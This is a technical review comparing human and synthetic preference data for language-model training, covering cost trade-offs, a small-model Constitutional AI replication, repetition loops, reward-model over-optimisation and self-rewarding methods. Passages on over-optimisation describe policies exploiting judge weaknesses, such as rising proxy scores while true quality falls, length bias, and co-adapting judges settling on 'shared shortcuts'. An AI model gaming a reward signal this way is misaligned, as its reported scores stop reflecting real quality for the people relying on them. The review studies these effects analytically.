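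Without any training, Qwen's win rate on summarization was 0.41. Training on 230 human pairs lowered it to 0.20, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover. With 12,000 pairs it reached 0.53. The researchers suggest that a small dataset damaged an existing skill before there was enough data to improve it, which would be a form of forgetting. But this result doesn't show that human labels are especially harmful, because the smallest synthetic summarization set contained about 5,200 pairs, and 230 synthetic pairs might have done similar damage.

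Human sources also differed widely in quality. HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, was the best for helpfulness. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Filtering it by subject and by the size of the vote difference didn't solve the problem. Like the gains from tools in Liu and colleagues' work, this suggests that how people produce a label can matter more than whether a person produced it.

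### Why a little human data helped in one study but not the other

Ashok and May found that adding a small share of human data improved a synthetic dataset, while Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic data did not beat using the better of the two alone. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies asked different questions.

Ashok and May fixed the number of examples, so each human example replaced one synthetic example. Banerjee and colleagues fixed the cost, so each human pair replaced about 127 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Their results also allow an approximate comparison at equal numbers, since they include about 10,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs, which cost $100, and 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000. For Llama and Qwen, the human pairs beat even the best synthetic result, so human data was better at equal numbers, as Ashok and May also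 found.

The two studies also used very different mixtures. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, so human pairs made up roughly 13 to 44% of the helpfulness mixtures and 22 to 60% of the summarization mixtures. Every mixture contained at least 9,500 human pairs. Ashok and May saw a large benefit from replacing 2.5% of a synthetic set with human data. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test the closest equivalent, which would be adding 125 human pairs, at a cost of about $160, to a large synthetic set.

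The studies also differed in how closely the human and synthetic training data matched the test data. Ashok and May took their human training examples from the same datasets as their test examples. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, the best human data came from HelpSteer3, but the test prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, on which they had modelled the synthetic conversations. This could have favoured the synthetic data. It can't be the whole explanation, because human pairs from Anthropic's dataset did worse than those from HelpSteer3, and in the summarization experiments the human data did match the test data.

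Simple mixing can also waste good human labels. If a developer pools all the pairs with equal weight and 87% are synthetic, 87% of the synthetic bias remains. The extra data can still help when there are only a few human labels, but 9,500 human labels may give more accurate results on their own. Frankel and colleagues observed a similar reversal with reward models when they kept the original labels on 5% of a preference dataset and had a smaller reward model label the rest.

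| Agreement between the labelling model and the original labels | Original labels only | All labels pooled | Adaptive weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 50% (random scorer) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The figures show how accurately the new reward model predicted held-out preferences. Pooling helped when the labelling model was fairly accurate and hurt otherwise. The adaptive method compares human and synthetic labels on the pairs that have both, then gives the synthetic ones less weight if they point in a different direction. This method did best in every row, but it also gained five points from a random scorer, whose labels carry no information about preferences, so some of its advantage must have another source. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also reports that correcting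 for a judge's bias works better than mixing its labels with human ones.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account. Under the error formula, adding accurate human labels to biased synthetic ones should at least improve on synthetic labels alone. Yet in summarization, Llama models trained on mixtures scored only 0.52 to 0.56, lower than those trained on either source alone. They also wrote shorter summaries, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training and 213 after human training. Perhaps the models learned conflicting styles from the two datasets.

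### How many synthetic examples replace a human one

Ashok and May estimated how many additional synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. The table combines their median estimates with the helpfulness prices from Banerjee and colleagues, $0.0102 per synthetic example and $1.30 per human one, so 200 human examples cost $260.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones | Cost | Synthetic examples per human example |
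|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 237 | $2 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (questions) | 6,006 | $61 | 30 |
| WANLI (fact-checking) | 16,905 | $172 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions) | 36,901 | $376 | 185 |

A human example costs about 127 times as much as a synthetic one, so human examples are the better value when replacing each one takes more than about 127 synthetic examples. Only FairyTaleQA passes that threshold. The prices come from a different task, and the estimates are very uncertain; for FairyTaleQA, the middle half of the estimates ranges from about 15,000 to 813,000. The calculation shows that the best choice can differ between tasks even at the same prices, but it doesn't give a general exchange rate between human and synthetic examples.

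### The evaluator and the generator

Most of the case for synthetic data at equal cost depends on gpt-oss-20b's judgement of the results. Banerjee and colleagues compared its judgements with those of two team members on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With so few comparisons, each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points.

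Random errors by the evaluator would pull win rates towards 50%, making the gap between two models look smaller, but they couldn't create an advantage for synthetic data. A systematic preference for text that resembles model output could create one. A second model judge agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarization comparisons, but these overall agreement rates don't rule out such a bias, which both models may share.

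A preference for long answers can't explain the results, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers on average. On summarization, however, the evaluator's instructions may have favoured these models. The evaluator was told to reject summaries that were badly formatted or longer than the original post, even if they covered more of the content. That would penalise models that had not yet learned when to stop, as is likely after only a few dozen updates.

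The best check is to have people compare the outputs of models trained on human labels with those of models trained on synthetic labels. Lee and colleagues did this and found no difference, so models trained on synthetic labels can satisfy human evaluators as well as model evaluators. Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, but Banerjee and colleagues also changed the prompts and answers, so the Banerjee results compare whole datasets and don't isolate the effect of replacing a human judge.

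On the other hand, the experiment may understate what synthetic data can do, because the synthetic answers came from an 8-billion-parameter model. That is about the same size as the models being trained and far weaker than the teacher models developers now use. A stronger generator would probably raise the level at which the synthetic curve flattens.

A more expensive generator need not raise the total cost much. The whole helpfulness dataset cost $1,068, of which $16 went on writing the conversations and $1,053 on judging every pair 32 times. A generator 50 times as expensive would raise the cost per pair from about 1.0 to 1.7 cents. Much of the spending on judgements may have been unnecessary, since a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, and repeated votes by one judge remove only its random errors.

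Human data could improve as well. Its helpfulness results were still improving at the largest budget, and the annotators behind these datasets may not have had the tools that helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The finding that synthetic data is a better use of a few hundred dollars is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the budget at which human data overtakes it.

### Levelling off and collapse

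None of these experiments could produce model collapse, because none repeated the loop. When synthetic data stops helping within a single round, the likely cause is a fixed gap between the synthetic labels and human preferences, or a generator whose output adds little new information.

Olmo got worse as its synthetic dataset grew. Its helpfulness win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 budget, and the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this decline, which occurred within one round of training, to overtraining on data of limited quality.

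A good result after one replacement is also weak evidence against collapse. Average scores can stay high while rare kinds of answer disappear, and these studies barely measured variety. Ashok and May counted duplicates, which is a crude measure of variety. All four synthetic fact-checking sets contained fewer duplicates than the human ones, but three of the four synthetic question sets contained more.

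## Constitutional AI on an 8-billion-parameter model

One small experiment has become a standard example of AI feedback causing model collapse. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied Constitutional AI to Meta's Llama 3-8B, whereas Anthropic had used a 52-billion-parameter model. The trained model gave harmful answers less often, but it became less helpful and ended some answers by repeating pleasantries endlessly. Zhang called this model collapse, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) repeats the finding as established.

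### What Zhang did

1. Zhang fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The resulting model was the baseline.
2. The baseline model answered harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection, then criticised and revised its answers as in Anthropic's procedure. One user asked about the most effective bank robbers in history. The first answer began a list with John Dillinger, and the revision stressed how serious bank robbery is.
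3. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of these revisions.
4. The new model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. This produced about 5,000 preference pairs for training.
5. Zhang trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

| Measure | Baseline | After Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (HEx-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
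| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a judge model scores the answers from 1 to 10. More than four-fifths of the loss came from the follow-ups. The unrounded scores are consistent with 79 or 80 answers per turn, each graded once. If individual scores have a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two averages of that many scores has a standard error of almost 0.5. The drop on the opening questions could then easily be due to chance, while the drop on the follow-ups is about twice the standard error.

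In Zhang's example of looping, the model repeatedly offers further help and wishes the user a great day. Zhang doesn't report how often this happened. Many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and Zhang concluded that the model had overfitted to them and learned to repeat whole sentences.

### Does "model collapse" fit?

Model collapse develops over repeated rounds, but Zhang ran the procedure only once. It came closest to a loop when the model, after training on revisions it had written, wrote the answer pairs for DPO. However, the repeated emojis were already in the first set of revisions, so they didn't result from errors building up over rounds.

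Schaeffer and colleagues collected their eight definitions of collapse from research on repeated training. Some, such as any rise in error, would fit a single round if applied loosely, but then almost any unsuccessful fine-tuning would count as collapse. Zhang describes collapse as models becoming unusable after training on recursively generated data, but a model whose first-turn score falls from 6.84 to 6.63 is still usable.

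The experiment also provides little evidence about synthetic preference labels. Zhang blames the model's answers, not GPT-4o's choices between them. Human raters told to choose the less harmful answer would have had no reason to reject one for its emojis, and if both answers looped, choosing either one would have kept the problem. The baseline had also learned from synthetic answers, so the experiment doesn't compare synthetic labels with human ones.

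### Looping caused by fine-tuning data

"Degeneration", an older term for repetitive output, describes the fault better. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on data with different amounts of repetition. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text.

| Fine-tuning data | Repetition in the data | Repetition in the output |
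|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Here, the human-written Wikipedia text led to more repetition than the model-written Alpaca answers. Some repetition is normal in good prose, but the trained models greatly amplified it. Part of the difference may come from length, since longer texts repeat more two-word sequences.

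*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a closer parallel. A model fine-tuned on 3,500 synthetic financial summaries repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, while a model trained on 1,000 did not. The paper attributes this to overfitting and a failure to learn when to stop.

A failure to stop could also explain Zhang's result, even if the emojis played no part. Some training scripts pad short examples with the same token that marks the end of an answer, then exclude all padding from the loss. The model never learns to produce that token, so it keeps writing after a complete answer, and another polite closing is a likely continuation. A user who replied to teddyyyy123 in *HF transformers fine-tune code hangs with Llama3 ?* described a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B that wrote nonsense after its answer until it reached the length limit. The same script worked with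 Mistral-7B. But if Zhang used one script throughout, the baseline should have looped too, and Zhang doesn't mention that it did.

Zhang did not count the emojis or train a comparison model on clean revisions, so the emoji explanation is plausible but untested. More broadly, researchers have not settled whether repetition comes mainly from the training text or from the trained network, according to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026).

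### Why the model became less helpful

Zhang attributes the lower MT-Bench score to a trade-off with safety, since a safer model may decline some toxic questions. But MT-Bench covers subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, where a model has little reason to refuse. A safety trade-off could explain the lower score only if the model had also become more cautious about harmless requests.

Forgetting is more likely, because Zhang describes no helpfulness data in either stage after the baseline, whereas Anthropic mixed it into both. Zhang also describes training on single questions with their revised answers, which could have weakened the model's handling of follow-up questions.

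The looping itself may also have lowered the score. MT-Bench keeps the model's first answer in the conversation when it asks the follow-up question, so a first answer that ends in a loop could disrupt the second. Zhang could test this by removing the repeated closings from the first answers and asking the follow-ups again.

Other replications give mixed evidence on helpfulness data. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) trained a Mistral 7B base model on self-revised answers and all of UltraChat, a dataset of helpful conversations. The MT-Bench score rose slightly, and DPO caused no clear loss. The revised answers came from Mistral's instruction-tuned model, which was already strong, so they may have improved helpfulness as well as safety.

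The project *contextual constitutional ai* instead began with Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Each training stage used 3,000 harmful prompts and only 800 helpfulness examples. The score fell about as much as Zhang's, mostly during SFT, and DPO recovered part of the loss. Roleplay and writing declined the most, while coding improved slightly.

*Constitutional AI from Base Models* tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with ten random seeds. Helpfulness barely changed, but safety barely changed either, probably because DPO used only 42 preference pairs.

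| Experiment | Helpfulness data | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Llama 3-8B | None described after the baseline | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| Hugging Face, Mistral 7B | All of UltraChat | about 6.25 | about 6.38 (after SFT) |
| *contextual constitutional ai*, Mistral 7B | 21% of each stage | 6.62 | 6.01 |
| *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, Llama 3B | Six human-written answers in SFT | 4.94 out of 5 | 4.90 out of 5 |

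The other three write-ups don't mention looping, but none reports measuring it. Hugging Face found other noise in the revisions, including openings like "sure, here is a revised response". It recommends worked examples, a carefully written system prompt or cleaning the revisions, especially for small models.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used written principles to give three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters new personalities. An outside model wrote the preferred answers for DPO, and each student model then trained on 12,000 transcripts it had written itself. For two benevolent personalities, most benchmark scores changed little. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 64.1% with one and 65.3% with the other, with standard errors of more than three points. The benchmarks measured the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, so they couldn't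 detect looping in generated text.

### Does self-improvement require a large model?

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is "an emergent property", meaning one that appears only in sufficiently large models. Testing this requires models of several sizes trained the same way, but Zhang trained only one. Anthropic's larger model also had more data, human helpfulness labels and a different reinforcement learning method, so the difference in results can't be attributed to size.

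Size seems to help gradually. Bai and colleagues found that larger models recognised harmful answers better. Small models still produced less harmful revisions when they first critiqued their own answers, but this step made little difference for large models.

Large models can also become repetitive. When trained for too long, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising the reward model's score, which is a different cause from noisy revisions. In OPT models, Li and colleagues saw repetition fall sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then level off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that endless verbatim loops were most visible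 in models of 26 and 31 billion parameters.

Models of similar size also differ in how well they criticise their own answers. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, suppressed the refusal behaviour of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then had the models answer 90 harmful prompts and revise the answers, without any training. The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to detect it. Suppressing refusals had also lowered Qwen's score on one test of moral judgement, so the comparison doesn't measure self-criticism alone. Still, the Llama results make it less likely that an 8-billion-parameter model is too small to criticise its own answers.

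In Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed about as helpful on 50 ordinary questions when it both criticised and revised its own training answers, but became less helpful when the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the criticism. The self-criticising version also got no better at rejecting nonsensical questions, so the training may have changed it very little.

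### Training on cleaned data

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang's 2026 course project at Stanford, used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove repeated sentences, emojis, stray foreign characters and unfinished endings from the revisions. Zhang instructed it to keep the meaning of every answer and never turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse. It cleaned the revisions before SFT, then cleaned both answers in each preference pair before GPT-4o compared them. The second cleaning was meant to keep any remaining repetition out of DPO.

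Training was stable. During DPO on 9,844 pairs, the reward margin, which is the gap between the implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, rose from 0.020 to 0.377. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher reward rose from 31.6% to 67.6%. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's word probabilities are, fell only slightly, from 1.199 to 1.136.

These figures can't establish that the model is "collapse-free", as Zhang describes it. DPO generates no new answers during training, so the figures describe the model's predictions on existing text, whereas looping appears when the model generates its own text. Zhang also notes that the curves match the "healthy portion" of the original run's curves, so a model that loops can have healthy-looking curves for at least part of its training. Margins also vary widely between successful runs. *Mistral 7B Constitutional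 AI*, the model card for a version trained by Hugging Face, reports a margin of 4.67, about 12 times as large as Zhang's, with almost the same accuracy (67%).

The project shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can train stably on cleaned data. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition but did not run them for the report, so it is unknown whether cleaning stopped the loops or restored helpfulness. The project also had no matching run on uncleaned data, and the new run used about twice as many preference pairs as the original.

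### An experiment that could settle the case

Zhang's original study had no group trained on human labels, no larger model trained in the same way and no repeated runs. Repeated runs matter because results can vary greatly with the random seed. In an early version of *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, before its developer fixed several bugs, the improvement in safety ranged from 4% to 71% across eight seeds.

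A better experiment would start from the same baseline, run every version with several seeds and change one part at a time:

- **Emojis:** Train on the raw revisions, on cleaned revisions, and on cleaned revisions with the emojis put back. If emojis cause the loops, the loops should disappear in the second version and return in the third.
- **Stopping:** Train on the raw revisions after checking that the end-of-answer token counts towards the loss. If the loops disappear, the training script was at fault.
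- **Human labels:** Replace the model's revisions with human-written answers in one version, and GPT-4o's choices with human choices in another. This would separate the effect of synthetic answers from that of synthetic preferences.
- **Helpfulness data:** Add ordinary conversations without reducing the safety data. If helpfulness recovers, forgetting becomes the likeliest explanation.
- **Size:** Train a larger Llama model on the small model's raw revisions, then on its own. The first test would show whether size protects a model from noisy data, and the second whether a larger model also writes better data.
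- **Repeated rounds:** Have each trained model write the revisions for the next. Only this version could produce model collapse in the usual sense.

Researchers should test each model after both SFT and DPO, because Zhang reports looping only in the final model. They should also compare answers of similar length. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three measures of looping all mainly tracked length. Fine-tuning appeared to make loops 29 times rarer, but the difference was entirely due to length.

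The tests should use the models without a repetition penalty, a setting that makes recently used words less likely. The penalty can hide loops without correcting what the model has learned, and it can damage normal wording. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports refusals such as "I cannot help with thus" when the penalty was high.

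## When the judge is retrained along with the model

A developer who trains a model on synthetic labels over several rounds has to decide whether and how to update the judge. In one common loop, the model writes answers, the judge labels them, and the developer trains the model on the labels. The developer then either retrains the judge on labelled answers from the updated model or uses the updated model as the judge.

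Retraining the judge is meant to keep it accurate as the policy's answers change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, but warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on "shared shortcuts".

### Over-optimising a fixed judge

Even a judge that never changes can lead a policy astray. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters. Its scores counted as the truth, and its choices trained smaller reward models, which then guided the policy. The small model's score kept rising during training, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. After reinforcement learning, the true score followed

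$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their scores stayed useful for longer. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that DPO produces a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model.

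Better judges can delay the decline in a policy's quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually earned almost the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. When a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same policies, those trained by judges that answered without reasoning had got much worse, while those trained by reasoning judges kept improving. The stronger model may share some weaknesses with the reasoning judges, so its scores could overstate the improvement.

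### Retraining the judge on fresh labels

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model with fresh labels. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$ to the true score, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, so it predicts no improvement in $a$, which reflects random errors in the reward model's scores.

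Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and replaced human raters with a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the larger model labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model before running reinforcement learning again.

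Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, as the formula predicts. For most methods the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample, although it took more computation each round. Accumulating data also helped against model collapse, but for a different reason. Here the old labels were as accurate as the new ones, and keeping them gave the reward model a wider range of answers to train on.

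Restarting the policy from the original SFT model each round was reliable, but continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo early over-optimisation, even though the new reward model was trained on correct labels for that policy's answers.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Wolf and colleagues brought in outside labels every round, whereas Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the policy produce the labels itself. Many later methods followed their approach, and DeepSeek now has the policy judge its own answers in a similar way.

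The researchers began with the base version of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers. They also taught it to judge answers, using 1,630 written assessments that each ended in a score out of five. A model wrote these assessments, but the researchers kept them only if the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They called the resulting model M1.

M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and discarded the pair if the two scores were equal. They trained M1 on 3,964 of these pairs with DPO to produce M2. M2 wrote and scored answers in the same way, and DPO on the resulting 6,942 pairs produced M3. Only two of the paper's three iterations used the model's own labels.

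| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as by people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
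| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaEval's AI judge may have rewarded length. They also compared the models' answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one and found the same upward trend, so length bias in AI judges is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

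Most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings. Before training on the assessments, the model ordered 65.1% of pairs as people had. Training on them raised this by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added three more. The test set had only 541 scored answers, so part of that last gain could be due to chance.

Four of the five knowledge and reasoning scores fell in both self-rewarding rounds. Yuan and colleagues say performance was mostly maintained, and suggest that their prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure. If so, the losses would be a mild case of forgetting. Win rates on mathematics and logical reasoning prompts did not improve either, and the researchers conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

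Despite its name, the loop also relied on two outside models. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 was used to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training, so a round could end before the policy deteriorated. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to run out eventually, but they stopped too early to see this happen.

### Why the gains run out

Later researchers ran more rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used self-rewarding as a baseline for Llama 3 8B, with an added control on answer length. The win rate over four rounds was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 points, while answer length stayed nearly constant. With Mistral-7B, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that self-rewarding brought only limited gains, some of which may have come from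 length bias, and that an outside reward model did better.

The levelling off happens partly because the policy's good and bad answers become alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers from each round of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine. DPO moves the two answers' probabilities in opposite directions, so when the answers are nearly the same, the two changes nearly cancel.

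A smaller gap also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one answer is better by 0.9 points, the judge ranks the pair correctly about 90% of the time. If it is better by only 0.1 points, this falls to about 56%.

Wang and colleagues maintained the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers by using the original SFT model's answers as the rejected ones whenever they scored lower than the current policy's worst. They also trained a temporary "future" model on the resulting pairs and used its answers as the chosen ones if they scored higher. With about the same compute, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The current policy still judged every answer, so the method strengthens the training signal but doesn't correct the judge's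 biases.

Training only on the best answers, without rejected ones, worked far worse. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own highest-rated answers, its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.0% and 9.6%, then fell to 8.8% and 6.6%.

Test size matters when interpreting a reported decline. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran self-rewarding on mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average over six tests went from 57.1% to 58.7%, then 58.5%, then 55.8%. The last drop came from the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the model answered six fewer questions correctly out of 70. On the other four tests, the average rose from 69.6% for the first model to 69.8% for the last. These results are better evidence that self-rewarding had stopped helping than that it did harm. Judging each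 step of a solution, instead of the whole answer, raised the average on those four tests by 1.3 points over the same period, compared with 0.2 for ordinary self-rewarding.

### A decline under a fixed judge

A clearer reversal occurred in an experiment where the judge never changed. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with three rounds of iterative DPO. After each round, the policy wrote new answers, a fixed outside reward model chose between them, and the researchers swapped 10% of the labels at random. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. On prompts from another dataset, the win rate over the SFT model fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

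This was not over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, because the score from the judge that supplied the labels fell as well, from 0.621 to 0.589. Fu and Xue blame the reference model. In ordinary DPO it stays fixed, but in their iterative version each round's policy became the next round's reference, so the limit on the policy's drift moved with the policy. If the labels express the same reward $r$ in every round, the optimal policy after $T$ rounds is

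$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \exp\left(\tfrac{T}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\right)$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same optimum as a single round with $\beta = 0.033$. Any consistent error in the labels grows along with the real preferences.

According to Fu and Xue, random label errors also build up from round to round. Their results support this only in part:

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
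|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The figures are win rates over the SFT model. With accurate labels, the policy was still improving in the third round, so repetition alone did not cause the decline. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which answer was better, yet three rounds of training did little damage. With 70% swapped, the policy learned the reversed preference. Only the rows for 10% and 30% show a gain followed by a loss, and both losses are about two points.

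### Merging earlier models

Fu and Xue's remedy is to build the reference model from all the earlier policies instead of the latest one. They average the parameters,

$$\theta^* = \sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the policy after round $t$ and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. The policies themselves stay frozen while training adjusts the weights to favour combinations that agree with the preference labels. A further term in the objective discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

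| Reference model for the next round | Win rate over SFT, round 2 | Win rate over SFT, round 3 | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% | 23.4% |
| Simple average of earlier policies | 62.4% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Learned weights | 62.9% | 68.4% | 38.8% |

Even the simple average avoided the decline. Merging also helped when no labels were swapped (70.8% with merging against 63.9% without, in the third round), so it does more than protect against random errors. It helped little when half the labels were wrong. Adjusting the DPO loss for the expected share of swapped labels instead reached 65.9%, which suggests that a developer who knows the error rate can get much of the benefit without merging.

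Weight averaging failed to remedy forgetting when training had moved the models far apart. Fu and Xue trained their policies in short rounds with a low learning rate, which probably kept them close enough to average well. They tested one small model for three rounds, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last. A reference merged from earlier policies also can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every round, because those policies all learned from that judge.

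### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repeated self-rewarding is stable and can overcome a poor starting model. In their theory the judge writes no assessment. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

If this reward is put into the formula for the optimal policy, with the current model as the reference, the result is

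$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round makes likely answers even more likely. With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. An answer that starts at 60%, with the only alternative at 40%, rises to 69%, 83% and 96% over three rounds.

The theory measures the model's starting confidence with a "condition number", $\kappa$, the average of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has $\kappa = 2$. The researchers prove that a single round can fail when $\kappa$ is large. In the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least about

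$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the starting value, $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the training could choose from. Over repeated rounds, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The best policy must be among those the training can produce, the model must keep a minimum confidence in its top-ranked answer throughout training, and that answer must stay ahead of the second-ranked answer by a fixed margin. The confidence assumption is hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives its top-ranked token a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and $\kappa$ is around 38,000.

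"Failure" here means that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less, so a model that gives a wrong answer a probability near 100% counts as a success. The theory therefore explains how self-rewarding can make a model more consistent, but not how it could bring the model closer to human preferences. To explain that, we would have to assume that the model's most likely answers are already good, an assumption that also matters when developers use majority votes as rewards. The proof doesn't directly cover Yuan and colleagues' method, because their written scores are a different kind of reward.

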